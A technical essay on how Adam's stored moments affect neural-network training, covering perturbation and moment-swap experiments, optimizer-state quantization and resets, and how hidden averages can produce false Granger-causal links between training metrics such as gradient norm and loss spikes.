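Two models can have almost the same loss but behave very differently. Adding noise of 10⁻⁵ to the weights at step 2,000 changed the model's most likely next token at 35.7% of positions 200 steps later, and changed 16.2% of answers on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Liu and colleagues explain that many of these changes occur where two tokens are almost equally likely, so swapping them barely affects the average loss. Increases and decreases in loss at different positions also cancel in the average.

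This makes a flat loss curve in a training log weak evidence against an influence of the moments. But random noise is also a poor substitute for what happens in ordinary training, because a gradient spike raises v for every parameter it reaches, while the noise raised some entries and lowered others. The small effect of the noise on loss therefore does not rule out a larger effect from a systematic change in v.

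The effects were much weaker in OLMo-1B, a 1.485-billion-parameter model that the team trained for another 2,000 steps. Held-out loss differed by about 0.0006 after 200 steps and 0.0002 after 1,000, and the most likely next token differed at about 2.3% of positions both times. OLMo-1B's peak learning rate was a fortieth of the small model's, but its β2, dataset and starting point were also different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate.

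### Why update norm predicted the separation

In the small model, the effect of adding noise to the weights depended strongly on the checkpoint. At a noise level of 10⁻⁵, the updates separated by 0.960 when starting from step 2,000 but by only 0.039 when starting from step 4,000. Liu and colleagues checked which measurements at the checkpoint correlated with the later separation, including their own sensitivity score, which tracks a tiny random change in the weights through a few simulated Adam steps.

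| Measured at the checkpoint | Correlation with later update separation |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.984 |
| Update norm | 0.979 |
| Sensitivity score | 0.640 |
| Curvature estimate | 0.216 |
| Gradient norm | −0.229 |

With only ten checkpoints, all from one run, update norm looks like an excellent predictor and gradient norm like a poor one. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval for the gradient-norm correlation would run from about −0.75 to 0.47, which allows for no relation or a moderate one in either direction. The interval for update norm would be about 0.91 to 0.995. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the checkpoints are not independent, since each includes the training that produced the previous one.

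Update norm correlates strongly with the later separation, but the learning-rate schedule can explain this without any effect of the normalized update. The learning rate rose for 1,000 steps and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so it was about 3.7 times higher at step 2,000 than at step 4,000. A higher learning rate makes each weight update larger and also allows later training to amplify a disturbance more, so it can raise both the update norm and the later separation. The stage of training changes with the schedule too, so steps 2,000 and 4,000 also differ in their weights and moments.

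A second run at 0.8 times the learning rate also had a sensitive checkpoint and a stable one, with separations of 0.783 and 0.160, so the contrast does not depend on one particular peak learning rate. The comparison does not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the stage of training, because the schedule had the same shape in both runs.

A comparison across three training runs with different random seeds better controls for learning rate and training stage. Liu and colleagues paired checkpoints from the same step, with learning rates within 1% of each other and similar validation losses, and chose the pairs whose sensitivity scores differed most. Over ten such pairs, the checkpoint with the higher score had a median separation only 0.003 larger, compared with the gap of 0.92 between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This suggests that most of the original contrast came from the learning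 rate, the stage of training or both, though the ten pairs reuse only three runs.

The team also trained with a controller that lowered the learning rate, damped m and slowed changes in v during selected parts of the run. It reduced the average separation between runs from 0.514 to 0.227 with timing based on the sensitivity score, 0.244 with timing based on gradient norm and 0.245 with timing based on update norm. Validation loss was 0.11 higher under the sensitivity schedule. Damping the optimizer makes runs separate less, but the controller made all three changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

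### Exchanging the moments between networks

An experimenter can swap real moments between two trained networks instead of using random noise. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, did this with small networks that compressed two signals into two numbers and then reconstructed both. Some networks learned to favor one signal because they received it with less noise, and others because its errors counted for more in the loss. After 500 updates, the two groups reconstructed the signals about equally well and favored the same one by almost the same amount.

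Takahashi then trained both groups for ten updates under conditions that favored the other signal. The networks that had received the less noisy signal shifted 0.195 further on a scale from −1 to 1, and 67.5% of them switched to favoring the other signal, compared with none in the other group. Clearing Adam's moments before the ten updates cut the difference in shift to 0.010, although it left the weights unchanged.

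Exchanging only v between the groups reversed the difference in how much their networks shifted, from +0.197 to −0.127. Exchanging only m left the difference nearly unchanged. These figures are averages over 40 random seeds, and the exchange left each network's weights unchanged. The experiment therefore isolates an effect of v much better than a reset, which clears both moments.

The networks that shifted further had a small v in the encoder, the part that compresses the signals. The gradients for reconstructing the two signals often pointed in opposite directions and mostly canceled, so Adam stored a small v and divided later gradients by it. When Takahashi forced the two groups to take steps of the same length, the difference fell from 0.191 to 0.030. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from step length, although fixing the length also changes the training rule.

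A further experiment changed the gradients while v was forming. Whenever the two tasks' gradients conflicted, Takahashi removed from each the part that opposed the other. Each task's gradient became smaller, but the squared norm of their sum rose because they canceled less. The encoder's v became 1.42 times larger. Giving this v alone to an unmodified network reduced its shift over ten updates by 0.047. Changing the direction of the earlier gradients therefore raised their total norm and, through v, reduced later movement.

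The difference between the groups was largest after 10 to 20 updates under the new conditions and had essentially disappeared after 500. This is consistent with new gradients gradually replacing the optimizer's memory of earlier ones, but the weights were also converging on similar solutions, which could explain some of the decline.

An arrow in the causal graph means that an influence exists, but that influence may not decide every outcome. Moments, for example, can matter much less when the outcome depends on large differences in the weights. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combines weights from two runs of networks that show grokking, a delayed jump in performance on new examples. The combined network then continues training with cleared moments or with the moments of either original run. One run's solution still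 transferred to the other in all three cases.

### Stale averages and periodic resets

Storing the moments with fewer bits saves memory, but it can also keep them from changing. At each step v changes by (1 − β2)(g² − v). If this change is less than half the gap between v and the next number the format can represent, rounding returns v to its old value (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026, *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*).

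In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. If v is 1.5 and β2 is 0.999, a gradient of zero would lower v by only 0.0015, and rounding would undo the change. To raise v, the squared gradient must be at least 5.4, so the gradient has to be about 1.9 times its usual size. The same pattern holds at other values of v, so with these settings and rounding to the nearest number, v can rise but never fall. After a gradient spike, it would stay high indefinitely instead of decaying with a half-life of 693 steps.

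Assuming normally distributed gradients, Topollai and Choromanska calculate that about 95% of updates leave v unchanged in BF16, and nearly 100% do in FP8, an 8-bit format. Their measurements in LLaMA models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters came within three percentage points of these figures. They estimate the resulting memory length of v by dividing its nominal length by the fraction of updates that change it. For BF16, this gives about 18,500 steps instead of 1,000, which is longer than the 10,000-step run of their smallest model. The first moment is much less affected in BF16 because each new gradient has a weight of 10%.

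They also randomly skipped updates to one of the moments while training a 60-million-parameter model. Skipping updates to v made the final loss gradually worse. Skipping updates to m was far more disruptive, which makes sense because m supplies the direction of each step.

The proposed remedy is to reset the moments to zero periodically. After a reset, the average is small at first, so the gaps between representable values near it are also small and new gradients can change it. The resets are far enough apart for the average to collect useful information, but close enough that it doesn't stop changing again. With β2 = 0.999, this gave reset periods of about 1,000 steps for BF16, 300 for FP8 and 200 for FP4, a 4-bit format.

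The most informative comparison used a 100-million-parameter model with reduced precision only in the optimizer's moments. The table gives the final validation losses. Stochastic rounding, the other remedy, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

| Treatment of the moments | FP32 (full precision) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 3.155 | 3.181 | 3.193 | 3.199 |
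| Ordinary rounding and resets | 3.161 | 3.158 | 3.159 | 3.166 |
| Stochastic rounding | – | 3.156 | 3.160 | 3.182 |
| Stochastic rounding and resets | – | 3.155 | 3.155 | 3.160 |

In BF16 and FP8, resets alone removed about nine tenths of the increase in loss caused by low precision. In full precision, they raised the loss by 0.006. Topollai and Choromanska give one figure per setting, so a difference that small could be chance.

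In full precision, the case most relevant to ordinary Adam, clearing both moments every 1,000 steps (about 20 times in the run) hardly changed the final loss. The old contents of v therefore seem to have mattered little over the whole run, perhaps because recent gradients soon rebuilt nearly the same value. In low precision, v no longer followed the gradients, and clearing it helped. Past gradients affect later loss most when the stored average no longer fits the current gradients.

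The larger improvements in the main experiments are harder to interpret. For a one-billion-parameter model with BF16 moments, the loss fell from 2.91 to 2.77, but that run combined resets with stochastic rounding. Another comparison suggests that v was the moment that needed resetting. With FP8 moments, resetting only v gave a loss of 3.212, compared with 3.223 for resetting both moments.

### What a reset changes besides memory

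A reset removes the direction stored in m and the scale stored in v. It can also change the size of the next updates, by an amount that depends on the step counter Adam uses for bias correction. Topollai and Choromanska's algorithm restarts this counter after each reset. Setting m and v to zero but leaving the counter running has a very different effect.

The table gives the update size after a reset for gradients of fixed size and random sign, with β1 = 0.9. The normal level is 0.23.

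| Steps after the reset | Counter restarted | Counter continues, β2 = 0.999 | Counter continues, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 2.16 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

If Adam's moment estimates are reset to zero while the step counter keeps running, then with β2 = 0.999 the first update is almost 14 times larger than normal, and updates are still three times too large after 100 steps. If the loss rises after such a reset, these large updates are the likely reason, so the rise is only weak evidence that the deleted estimates held useful information.

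An error in the step counter can change the effective learning rate even without a reset. OLMo-core's *optim* documentation describes a bug in the step-skipping version of AdamW that kept the counter from increasing, which made the effective learning rate 2.2 times the configured value. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, keeping the bias correction at its step-1 value produces this factor, since √0.05 / 0.1 is about 2.24.

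*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a protocol that addresses some of these problems. It clears m and v, leaves the weights unchanged, keeps the data order fixed and optionally warms up the learning rate afterwards. The paper suggests comparing the branches with and without the reset after one or two half-lives, because other influences accumulate over longer periods. But with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, one to two half-lives are 7 to 13 steps for m and 693 to 1,386 for v. During the first 7 to 13 steps, the reset affects both moments, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

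Raising the learning rate gradually after a reset limits the burst, but it also introduces a second difference from a run that kept its moments. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) compares continuations of a language model from the same checkpoint. The branches that discarded Adam's moments also started a new learning-rate schedule with a 250-step warmup, while those that kept the moments continued the old schedule. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the moments, the schedule or both.

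In a cleaner comparison from the same experiments, the program rescaled some of the weights without changing what the model computed. It also multiplied m by the same factor as the gradients, and v by the square of that factor. Both this branch and its control kept their moments and their schedule, but the rescaled model still ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 0.058 higher than the control. Adam's normalized update does not scale with the weights, so the same learning rate produced a different relative change in the rescaled ones.

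## When a hidden average makes one metric seem to drive another

Takahashi had access to v and could swap it between networks. Someone who has only a training log must infer influence from the order in which metrics change, often with a Granger test. The test checks whether one metric's past values improve forecasts of another. Adam's stored averages can produce such an improvement even if changing the first metric would not affect the second.

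### The Granger regression and an unrecorded series

To test whether X Granger-causes Y, an analyst fits two linear regressions to the log. The first forecasts Y from its own last p values. The second adds the last p values of X:

Yₜ = c + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ + error

Yₜ = c′ + a′₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a′ₚYₜ₋ₚ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₚXₜ₋ₚ + error

If the true b coefficients are all zero, past X adds nothing. An F-test checks whether the measured improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

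F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2p − 1)]

Here RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared forecast errors of the two regressions, and n is the number of data points. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo, 2025) points out that the improvement can come from a direct effect, but also from a common cause, an indirect path or a badly specified model.

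Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, show how far an unrecorded series can distort the coefficients. In their example, two recorded series and a hidden one, Z, develop as follows, with independent noise added to each at every step:

X1ₜ = 0.9 · X1ₜ₋₁ + 0.5 · Zₜ₋₁

X2ₜ = 0.1 · X1ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · X2ₜ₋₁ + 0.8 · Zₜ₋₁

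Zₜ = 0.9 · Zₜ₋₁

X2 has no effect on X1, but a regression on the two recorded series gives X2 a coefficient of 0.35 in the equation for X1, even with unlimited data. The same regression estimates the real effect of X1 on X2 as 0.08, when the true value is 0.1, so the false effect appears more than four times as large as the real one. The false effect arises because X2 contains a large share of Z, which makes X2's previous value a good substitute for the missing series. For the same reason, the regression gives X2 a coefficient of 0.65 on its own past, when the true value is 0.1.

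### Two readings of the same hidden series

An even simpler case has no influence between the recorded metrics at all. Let a hidden series z keep a share ρ of its value from each step to the next:

zₜ = ρ · zₜ₋₁ + new noise

Metric X equals z, and metric Y equals z plus independent measurement noise. Suppose ρ is 0.95, and z and the measurement noise both have variance 1.

Past values of Y give only an imprecise estimate of z, so a forecast of the next Y from them has an error variance of 1.31. Adding past X, which gives the last value of z exactly, lowers the error variance by 16%, to 1.10. Past Y doesn't improve a forecast of the next X, because the last X already contains all the past information relevant to it. With enough data, a Granger test would therefore indicate that X causes Y and that Y does not cause X, although neither affects the other.

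Adding measurement noise to X makes X and Y each seem to drive the other. The table gives the reduction in error variance for the best linear forecast from the whole past, with the noise variance of Y fixed at 1.

| Noise variance of X | Reduction for Y from adding past X | Reduction for X from adding past Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

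The direction of the larger effect between X and Y depends only on which metric measures z with less noise, and the less noisy metric looks like the main cause.

Noise can also distort how real influences appear. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, written for brain research, simulates two signals that affect each other equally. With white noise added to one of them, the clean signal appeared to have the stronger influence. *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding, 2007) simulates one series that affects a second but is not affected by it. With heavy noise in the readings of the first series, the second appeared to be the cause and the first appeared to have no effect.

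Nalatore and colleagues prove that, when influence runs only one way, noise in the measurements of the cause makes the effect seem to influence the cause. This false influence grows with the noise and with the persistence of the cause. Noise in the measurements of the effect can hide the real influence but cannot create a false one. *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* uses a causal graph to explain such reversals. The true value of the cause affects both its own next measurement and the other series, so it becomes a hidden common cause of the two measured series. Even if update size affects the loss, a poor measurement of update size could therefore make the loss seem to affect the updates.

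### The same example with Adam's second moment

For Adam, let z be the mismatch between √v and the current size of the gradients. When √v is too small for the current gradients, updates are larger than usual and, if training is well within the stability limit, the loss falls faster. A mismatch fades at the rate at which old gradients lose weight in v, so with β2 = 0.999 we can set ρ to 0.999.

Update size measures this mismatch with fairly little noise because it averages over millions of parameters. The change in loss is a noisier measure because it depends strongly on which examples are chosen. Suppose that z has variance 1, the noise in update size has variance 0.01 and the noise in the loss change has variance 100. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

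In a Granger regression with ten lags, past update size lowers the error variance of the loss-change forecast by only about 0.9%, but a log of 10,000 steps would make this highly significant. For large samples, the test statistic can be the sample size times the logarithm of the ratio of error variances, compared with a chi-squared distribution. Its expected value here is about 100, well above the 5% threshold of 18.3 for ten lags. Past loss changes improve the forecast of update size by about a thousandth of a percent, which is too little for the test to detect. The test would therefore appear to show a clear one-way effect of update size on loss.

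The arrow is false in this model because changing a past update without changing v would not affect the later loss. In real training, however, each update changes the weights and therefore the loss. In the earlier example of two runs on the same slope, the first update caused a tenth of the loss gap that it predicted. A regression on a real log would mix such causal effects with the predictive power that comes from v.

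The model also leaves out the feedback from gradients into v, through which past updates do affect later ones. The weights are another hidden series, with a longer memory than v. A single z also cannot represent a separate mismatch for each parameter. Finally, the model treats the noise in successive loss changes as independent, but successive differences between logged losses share a loss value, so their noise is correlated.

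### When the metrics respond at different times

Two metrics can also respond to a hidden series after different delays. Chattopadhyay (2014) recounts an example from Granger in *Causality Networks*. A hidden series of random shocks reaches X after one step and Y after two, and each metric has its own independent noise. If all three sources of noise have equal variance, using the latest X to predict the next Y lowers the error variance by 25%, while past Y doesn't help predict the next X. The hidden series has no memory, so the delay alone makes X appear to drive Y. Chattopadhyay adds that a false effect in only one direction is unlikely in physical systems, and that an unobserved common cause more often makes two series seem to affect each other.

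In Adam, the delays come from the optimizer and from the choice of metric. For example, after a lasting rise in gradient size, the gradient norm changes at once, but the update size can take 17 steps to peak. The loss then reflects the accumulated effects of many updates. A delay can either strengthen or counteract the apparent influence of the less noisy metric on the other, depending on which metric responds first.

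The next table returns to the example with ρ = 0.95. X is again an exact reading of z, but it now arrives late. Y is an immediate reading with a noise variance of 1.

| Delay of X | Reduction for Y from adding past X | Reduction for X from adding past Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 16.4% | 0% |
| 1 step | 10.3% | 8.9% |
| 2 steps | 6.0% | 15.1% |
| 5 steps | 1.0% | 22.4% |

When the clean metric, X, is delayed by one step, it still looks slightly more like the cause than the noisy metric, Y. By two steps, Y looks more like the cause, because it reflects changes in z that have not yet reached X. At five steps, the spurious influence runs almost entirely from Y to X.

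A very large difference in noise can outweigh a much longer delay. If the forecasts use the whole past, delaying update size by 20 steps in the model of Adam lowers its false contribution only from 0.35% to 0.31%. The loss change is so noisy that 20 steps of it contain little information about the mismatch. The first metric to move in a log is therefore not necessarily the one a Granger test would identify as the cause.

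### How persistence inflates significance

So far the two metrics have shared a hidden series, which gives them a real correlation. Persistence can also make unrelated metrics look correlated. If both drift slowly, they will often move in the same direction for a long time, and a test that assumes the steps are independent will count that one coincidence many times.

The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of independent points that would give an equally precise estimate of the correlation. For two unrelated series in which each value keeps a fixed share of the last one plus new noise, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula that the statistician Maurice Bartlett published in 1935:

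N_eff = N · (1 − ρ_X · ρ_Y) / (1 + ρ_X · ρ_Y)

N is the number of steps, and ρ_X and ρ_Y are the correlations of each series with its own value one step earlier. If both are 0.999, their product is 0.998 and the fraction is about 1/1,000. A log of 100,000 steps then gives about as much information on the correlation between X and Y as 100 independent points.

The formula fits v well when gradient size is stable. If the squared gradients are independent from step to step, v follows exactly the kind of process the formula assumes, with a correlation of β2 between neighboring values. For example, take two parameters with unrelated gradients at β2 = 0.999. Over 100,000 steps, the correlation between their v values will typically be around 0.1, positive or negative. Under a standard test, any correlation beyond 0.006 counts as significant, so the two would appear related about 95% of the time.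 Correcting for the correlation between neighboring values raises the threshold to about 0.2.

| ρ of the first series | ρ of the second series | Effective sample size for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 2,600 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 5,300 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5,100 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 100,000 |

The last row shows that the inflation occurs only when both series are persistent. A loss curve smoothed over hundreds of steps is persistent, so comparing it with a slow series such as v is risky. The problem is much smaller for raw changes in loss from batch to batch, which are mostly noise.

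Afyouni and colleagues show the effect in real data by correlating brain signals from two people, which should be unrelated. One region in the first person appeared to correlate significantly with 40 of 114 regions in the second. After they corrected for persistence using a more general formula, three correlations remained significant, about as many as chance would produce.

Granger tests handle persistence better, because the regression first accounts for past values of the metric it forecasts. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* that this is enough only when the sample is large. In their simulations of unrelated series with 512 points, the usual Granger tests gave too many false positives, and adding lags made this worse. On brain recordings, one common version found an effect in more than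 65% of cases where the expected rate was 5%. As the samples grew, the Granger tests approached the correct rate, but ordinary correlation tests did not improve, because the effective sample size stays a fixed fraction of the actual size.

However, more data does not remove a false causal link created by a hidden common cause. One metric really does improve the forecast of the other, so the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the model of Adam, going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps would raise the expected statistic from about 100 to about 900. Long logs therefore protect a Granger test against chance results but make this kind of false link look more significant.

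Removing slow trends before the test can introduce another error. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) measured whether random fluctuations in the loss of individual training images carry over between epochs, which are full passes through the data. After subtracting a five-point moving average, the measured correlation was −0.30 at a lag of one epoch and −0.35 at two. The same procedure produces exactly these values from pure noise, because each point is part of the averages subtracted from its neighbors. After subtracting a straight-line trend instead, the correlations were about −0.02, close to what that method gives for pure noise. This supports treating the noise in the loss as independent from one reading to the next, although successive training steps are much closer together than epochs.

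### Which conditions favor a false arrow

A hidden average can make one metric seem to drive another only if it varies enough to affect both, so the first thing to check is whether the scale of the gradients drifts, as it often does. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that for most optimizers the gradient norm tends to rise during training when the learning rate follows a cosine or linear schedule. The norm was steadier when the learning rate stayed constant until the last fifth of the run. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient norm more than doubled toward the end.

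The paper attributes the rise to weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves its output unchanged, so smaller weights mean proportionally larger gradients. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) observed this in an AdamW run with 1.2 billion parameters, where the weights in the attention layers shrank and their gradients grew as the learning rate fell. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports a similar dependence on weight decay for a different training method. The gradient norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was more stable with 0.002.

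Suppose the gradient norm doubles at a steady relative rate over 2,000 steps, and every parameter's gradient grows in the same proportion. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the magnitude lag makes updates at the end about 28% larger than normal. With β2 = 0.95, they are only 0.3% larger. The falling learning rate is another common cause here, since it affects both the loss and the weights behind the drift. Most logs include the learning rate, so an analyst can add it to the regression.

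Most of this variation disappears when gradients are stationary, meaning their typical size does not change. For a single parameter with normally distributed noise and β2 = 0.999, √v still fluctuates by about 1.6% around its usual value, and each fluctuation lasts for hundreds of steps. If these fluctuations are independent across a million parameters, they nearly cancel in the update size, but fluctuations that all parameters share, for example after a series of unusual batches, do not.

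A flat gradient-norm curve is only partial evidence of stationary gradients, because the norm can stay constant while gradients grow in one layer and shrink in another. A mostly flat curve can also have short spikes. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a run in which the gradient norm stayed near 0.10 for most of training but reached 24.5 in the largest of a handful of spikes, each of which coincided with a brief spike in the loss. Without clipping, one such gradient would dominate v for many steps and could also dominate a regression based on squared errors.

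The effect of memory length depends on the lags in the test. The mismatch from 100 steps ago still predicts about 82% of its current variance with β2 = 0.999, but less than 0.01% with β2 = 0.95. Short memory therefore removes false causal links at long lags, but not at lags of a few steps. If we lower ρ to 0.95 in the model of Adam but keep the variance of z the same, past update size still improves the forecast of the loss change by 0.8%. In training, the variance would usually shrink as well, because a short memory keeps √v closer to the current gradient size.

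Testing too few lags makes the problem worse when the memory is long. At ρ = 0.999, ten past loss changes give little information about z, so update size seems to add 0.9%. Using the whole past of the loss change in the regression averages out more of its noise and lowers the apparent contribution to 0.35%. More lags can reduce this false contribution, but they cannot remove it while update size remains the less noisy measure of z.

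Fernández-Hernández and colleagues stress that giving m and v equal decay rates removes only the magnitude lag. Unequal memories therefore matter mainly when the gradient scale drifts. Setting both rates to 0.999 would also give m a memory of 1,000 steps, making it another slow common cause. Equal memories help most when both are short and the gradient scale changes gradually.

The last condition is that the recorded metrics don't capture the full state. In the example with two readings, past X would no longer help forecast Y if z itself were added to the regression. Recording the average of v would help in the same way if all of Adam's denominators rose and fell together. If v rises in some layers and falls in others, the average hides both changes, and the gradient norm or update size may still contain information about them. Infrequent logging loses more information. *Validity of time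 reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which keeping only one of every few points in a series made standard Granger tests indicate influence in the wrong direction.

### Why reversing time does not rule out a hidden cause

Some analysts check a Granger result by rerunning the test on the same data in reverse order. If X comes before Y, reversing time should put Y before X, so the apparent influence of X should weaken or change direction. Winkler and colleagues score each direction by predicting one series with and without the other, then taking the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without the other series to the error variance with it. They subtract the score for Y → X from the score for X → Y, and conclude that X influences Y if this net score is lower in reversed time. They prove that the method finds the right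 direction for linear series when influence runs only one way and the remaining noise in the two series is uncorrelated.

The method works well against false arrows that come only from noise. Granger scores depend on how strongly the two series correlate at each lag. When X and Y are immediate readings of the same z, the correlation between X now and Y five steps ago equals the correlation between X now and Y five steps ahead, so reversing time doesn't change the scores. With a noise variance of 0.1 in X, for example, the reductions are 12.5% and 1.4% in both time directions, and the test correctly finds no influence. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* reports a similar result from its simulation with one noisy signal. The dominant arrow did not flip, which showed that noise had caused it.

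Different delays break this symmetry. In the example where X arrives five steps late, past Y reduces the error for X by 22.4%, and past X reduces the error for Y by 1.0%. In reversed time, X comes five steps early, so past X reduces the error for Y by 23.8%, and past Y no longer helps to forecast X. The apparent direction reverses as it would for a real influence, so the test wrongly confirms that Y affects X. With a delay of one step, the ordinary scores slightly favor X → Y and the comparison with reversed time favors Y → X, although neither influence exists.

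Winkler and colleagues simulated a hidden common cause by generating pairs of series that did not affect each other but both depended on a third, with random coefficients over five lags. Each series had 2,000 points, and they repeated the experiment 300 times. Both the standard test and the time-reversed test gave false positives, although the time-reversed test gave almost none when the two series were mixtures of independent signals. The tutorial review simulated a hidden signal that reached one series after one step and another after two. The first series appeared to influence the second until the regression included the hidden signal.

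Even a complete set of one-way tests would not be enough for training, because gradients and updates influence each other. Chvosteková, Jakubík and Krakovská (2021), in *Granger Causality on forward and Reversed Time Series*, found that methods based on time reversal could not correctly detect two-way influence. On a training log, such a test could show influence between updates and gradients in only one direction.

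## What published training logs show about gradient norm and later loss

The closest published test of whether gradient norm predicts later loss is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models. The team checked whether high gradient norms came before loss spikes in the pretraining log of its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The run had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps, and the second used a different data mixture.

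To detect spikes, the team compared each loss with the median loss over a trailing window as long as 1% of the run:

zₜ = (lossₜ − medianₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of typical fluctuation that a few extreme values barely affect. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations are normally distributed. A spike begins at the first step where z is above 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Half of the first phase's spikes lasted four steps or fewer.

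The team then modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, based on the gradient norm in the preceding steps. The model also controlled for the number of recent spikes and how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Without these controls, a cluster of spikes could make the gradient norm look predictive, because one spike raises the norm shortly before the next.

When the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive power in either phase.

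Even the ten-step signal would be a poor warning of a spike. On the path that led to the final model, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps in the first phase. When the norm is two standard deviations above average, the estimated chance rises to roughly one in 700, so nearly all warnings at that level would be false.

The K2 Team does not treat the rise as an independent warning, because it comes so close to the spike that it may be part of the spike. In an oscillation along one curved direction, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, while the extra loss grows with the square of that distance, so the gradient can rise noticeably before the loss does. When the oscillation is half the size needed to reach z = 5, it adds only 1.25 to z, which is hard to tell from noise, but its contribution to the gradient is already half of what it will be at the threshold.

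### The ten-step window and Adam's memory

The run used AdamW with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, so m has a memory length of 10 steps and v of 20. The ten-step window matches the memory length of m, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the analysts chose the window. An influence lasting only three steps would also appear in that window alone.

Earlier steps show no effect even though their gradients still contribute to Adam's v. Just before a possible spike, gradients from the last ten steps make up 40% of the weight in v, and those from 11 to 100 steps earlier make up 59%. The lack of an effect could be due to two opposing effects that cancel. Large past gradients raise v and shorten the next steps, which should make a spike less likely, but they may also be a sign that the weights are in an unstable region, where a spike is more likely.

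The positive effect in the last ten steps is also ambiguous. In the earlier example of a one-step gradient spike at β2 = 0.95, noisy parameters took larger steps than usual for about nine steps and smaller ones after that. Adam's memory could therefore produce the association that the team found, but so could a loss spike that has already begun. The reported controls don't include m or v, so the regression cannot separate these explanations. (The time since the last spike does carry some information about v, because a spike leaves large squared gradients in it.)

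The learning rate schedule is less of a problem as a common cause here than in many runs, because the learning rate stayed at its peak after warmup in both phases. A changing schedule could explain much of the checkpoint correlations that Liu and colleagues reported. But the result concerns only the start of rare spikes, so we can't tell from it whether a slightly higher gradient norm predicts a slightly higher or lower loss in the long stretches between them.

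### Spikes that return after a restart

The K2 Team's restarts give some evidence that state missing from the logs affects whether the loss spikes. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team resumed the run from its checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. When the team resumed from step 196,000 instead, the run passed the same point without a spike.

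Something in the saved state apparently made the spike likely. A checkpoint contains both the weights and the optimizer's moments, so the replays cannot show which was responsible. The deeper rollback solved the problem only briefly. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back further.

Other reports also suggest that data alone does not explain spikes. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that batches skipped after a spike caused no spike when the model trained on them later. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping the triggering batches and reverting the optimizer state only postponed brief spikes. It concludes that the parameters, the optimizer state or both contribute. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026),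 the mechanism behind spikes in large pretraining runs is still an open question.

### Gradient norm over a whole run

*K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, describes how the gradient norm changed over 1.25 million steps. Apart from brief spikes, it drifted upward, peaked about halfway through training and then declined, though it stayed above its initial level. The loss followed the usual downward trend, so its correlation with the gradient norm was negative before the peak and positive after it. Both trends are so slow that even a million steps contain few independent observations of how gradient norm and loss are related.

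Gradient norm spikes and loss spikes were both more frequent early in the run, with the vast majority of loss spikes in the first 40% of training. The learning rate, which followed a cosine curve down from its peak, could explain this shared timing. *K2-Horizon* supports this explanation. In its runs with a constant peak learning rate, between 43% and 67% of spikes fell in the first 40% of training, compared with 91% in its one run with a cosine schedule. That run also trained the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, so the schedule was not the only difference.

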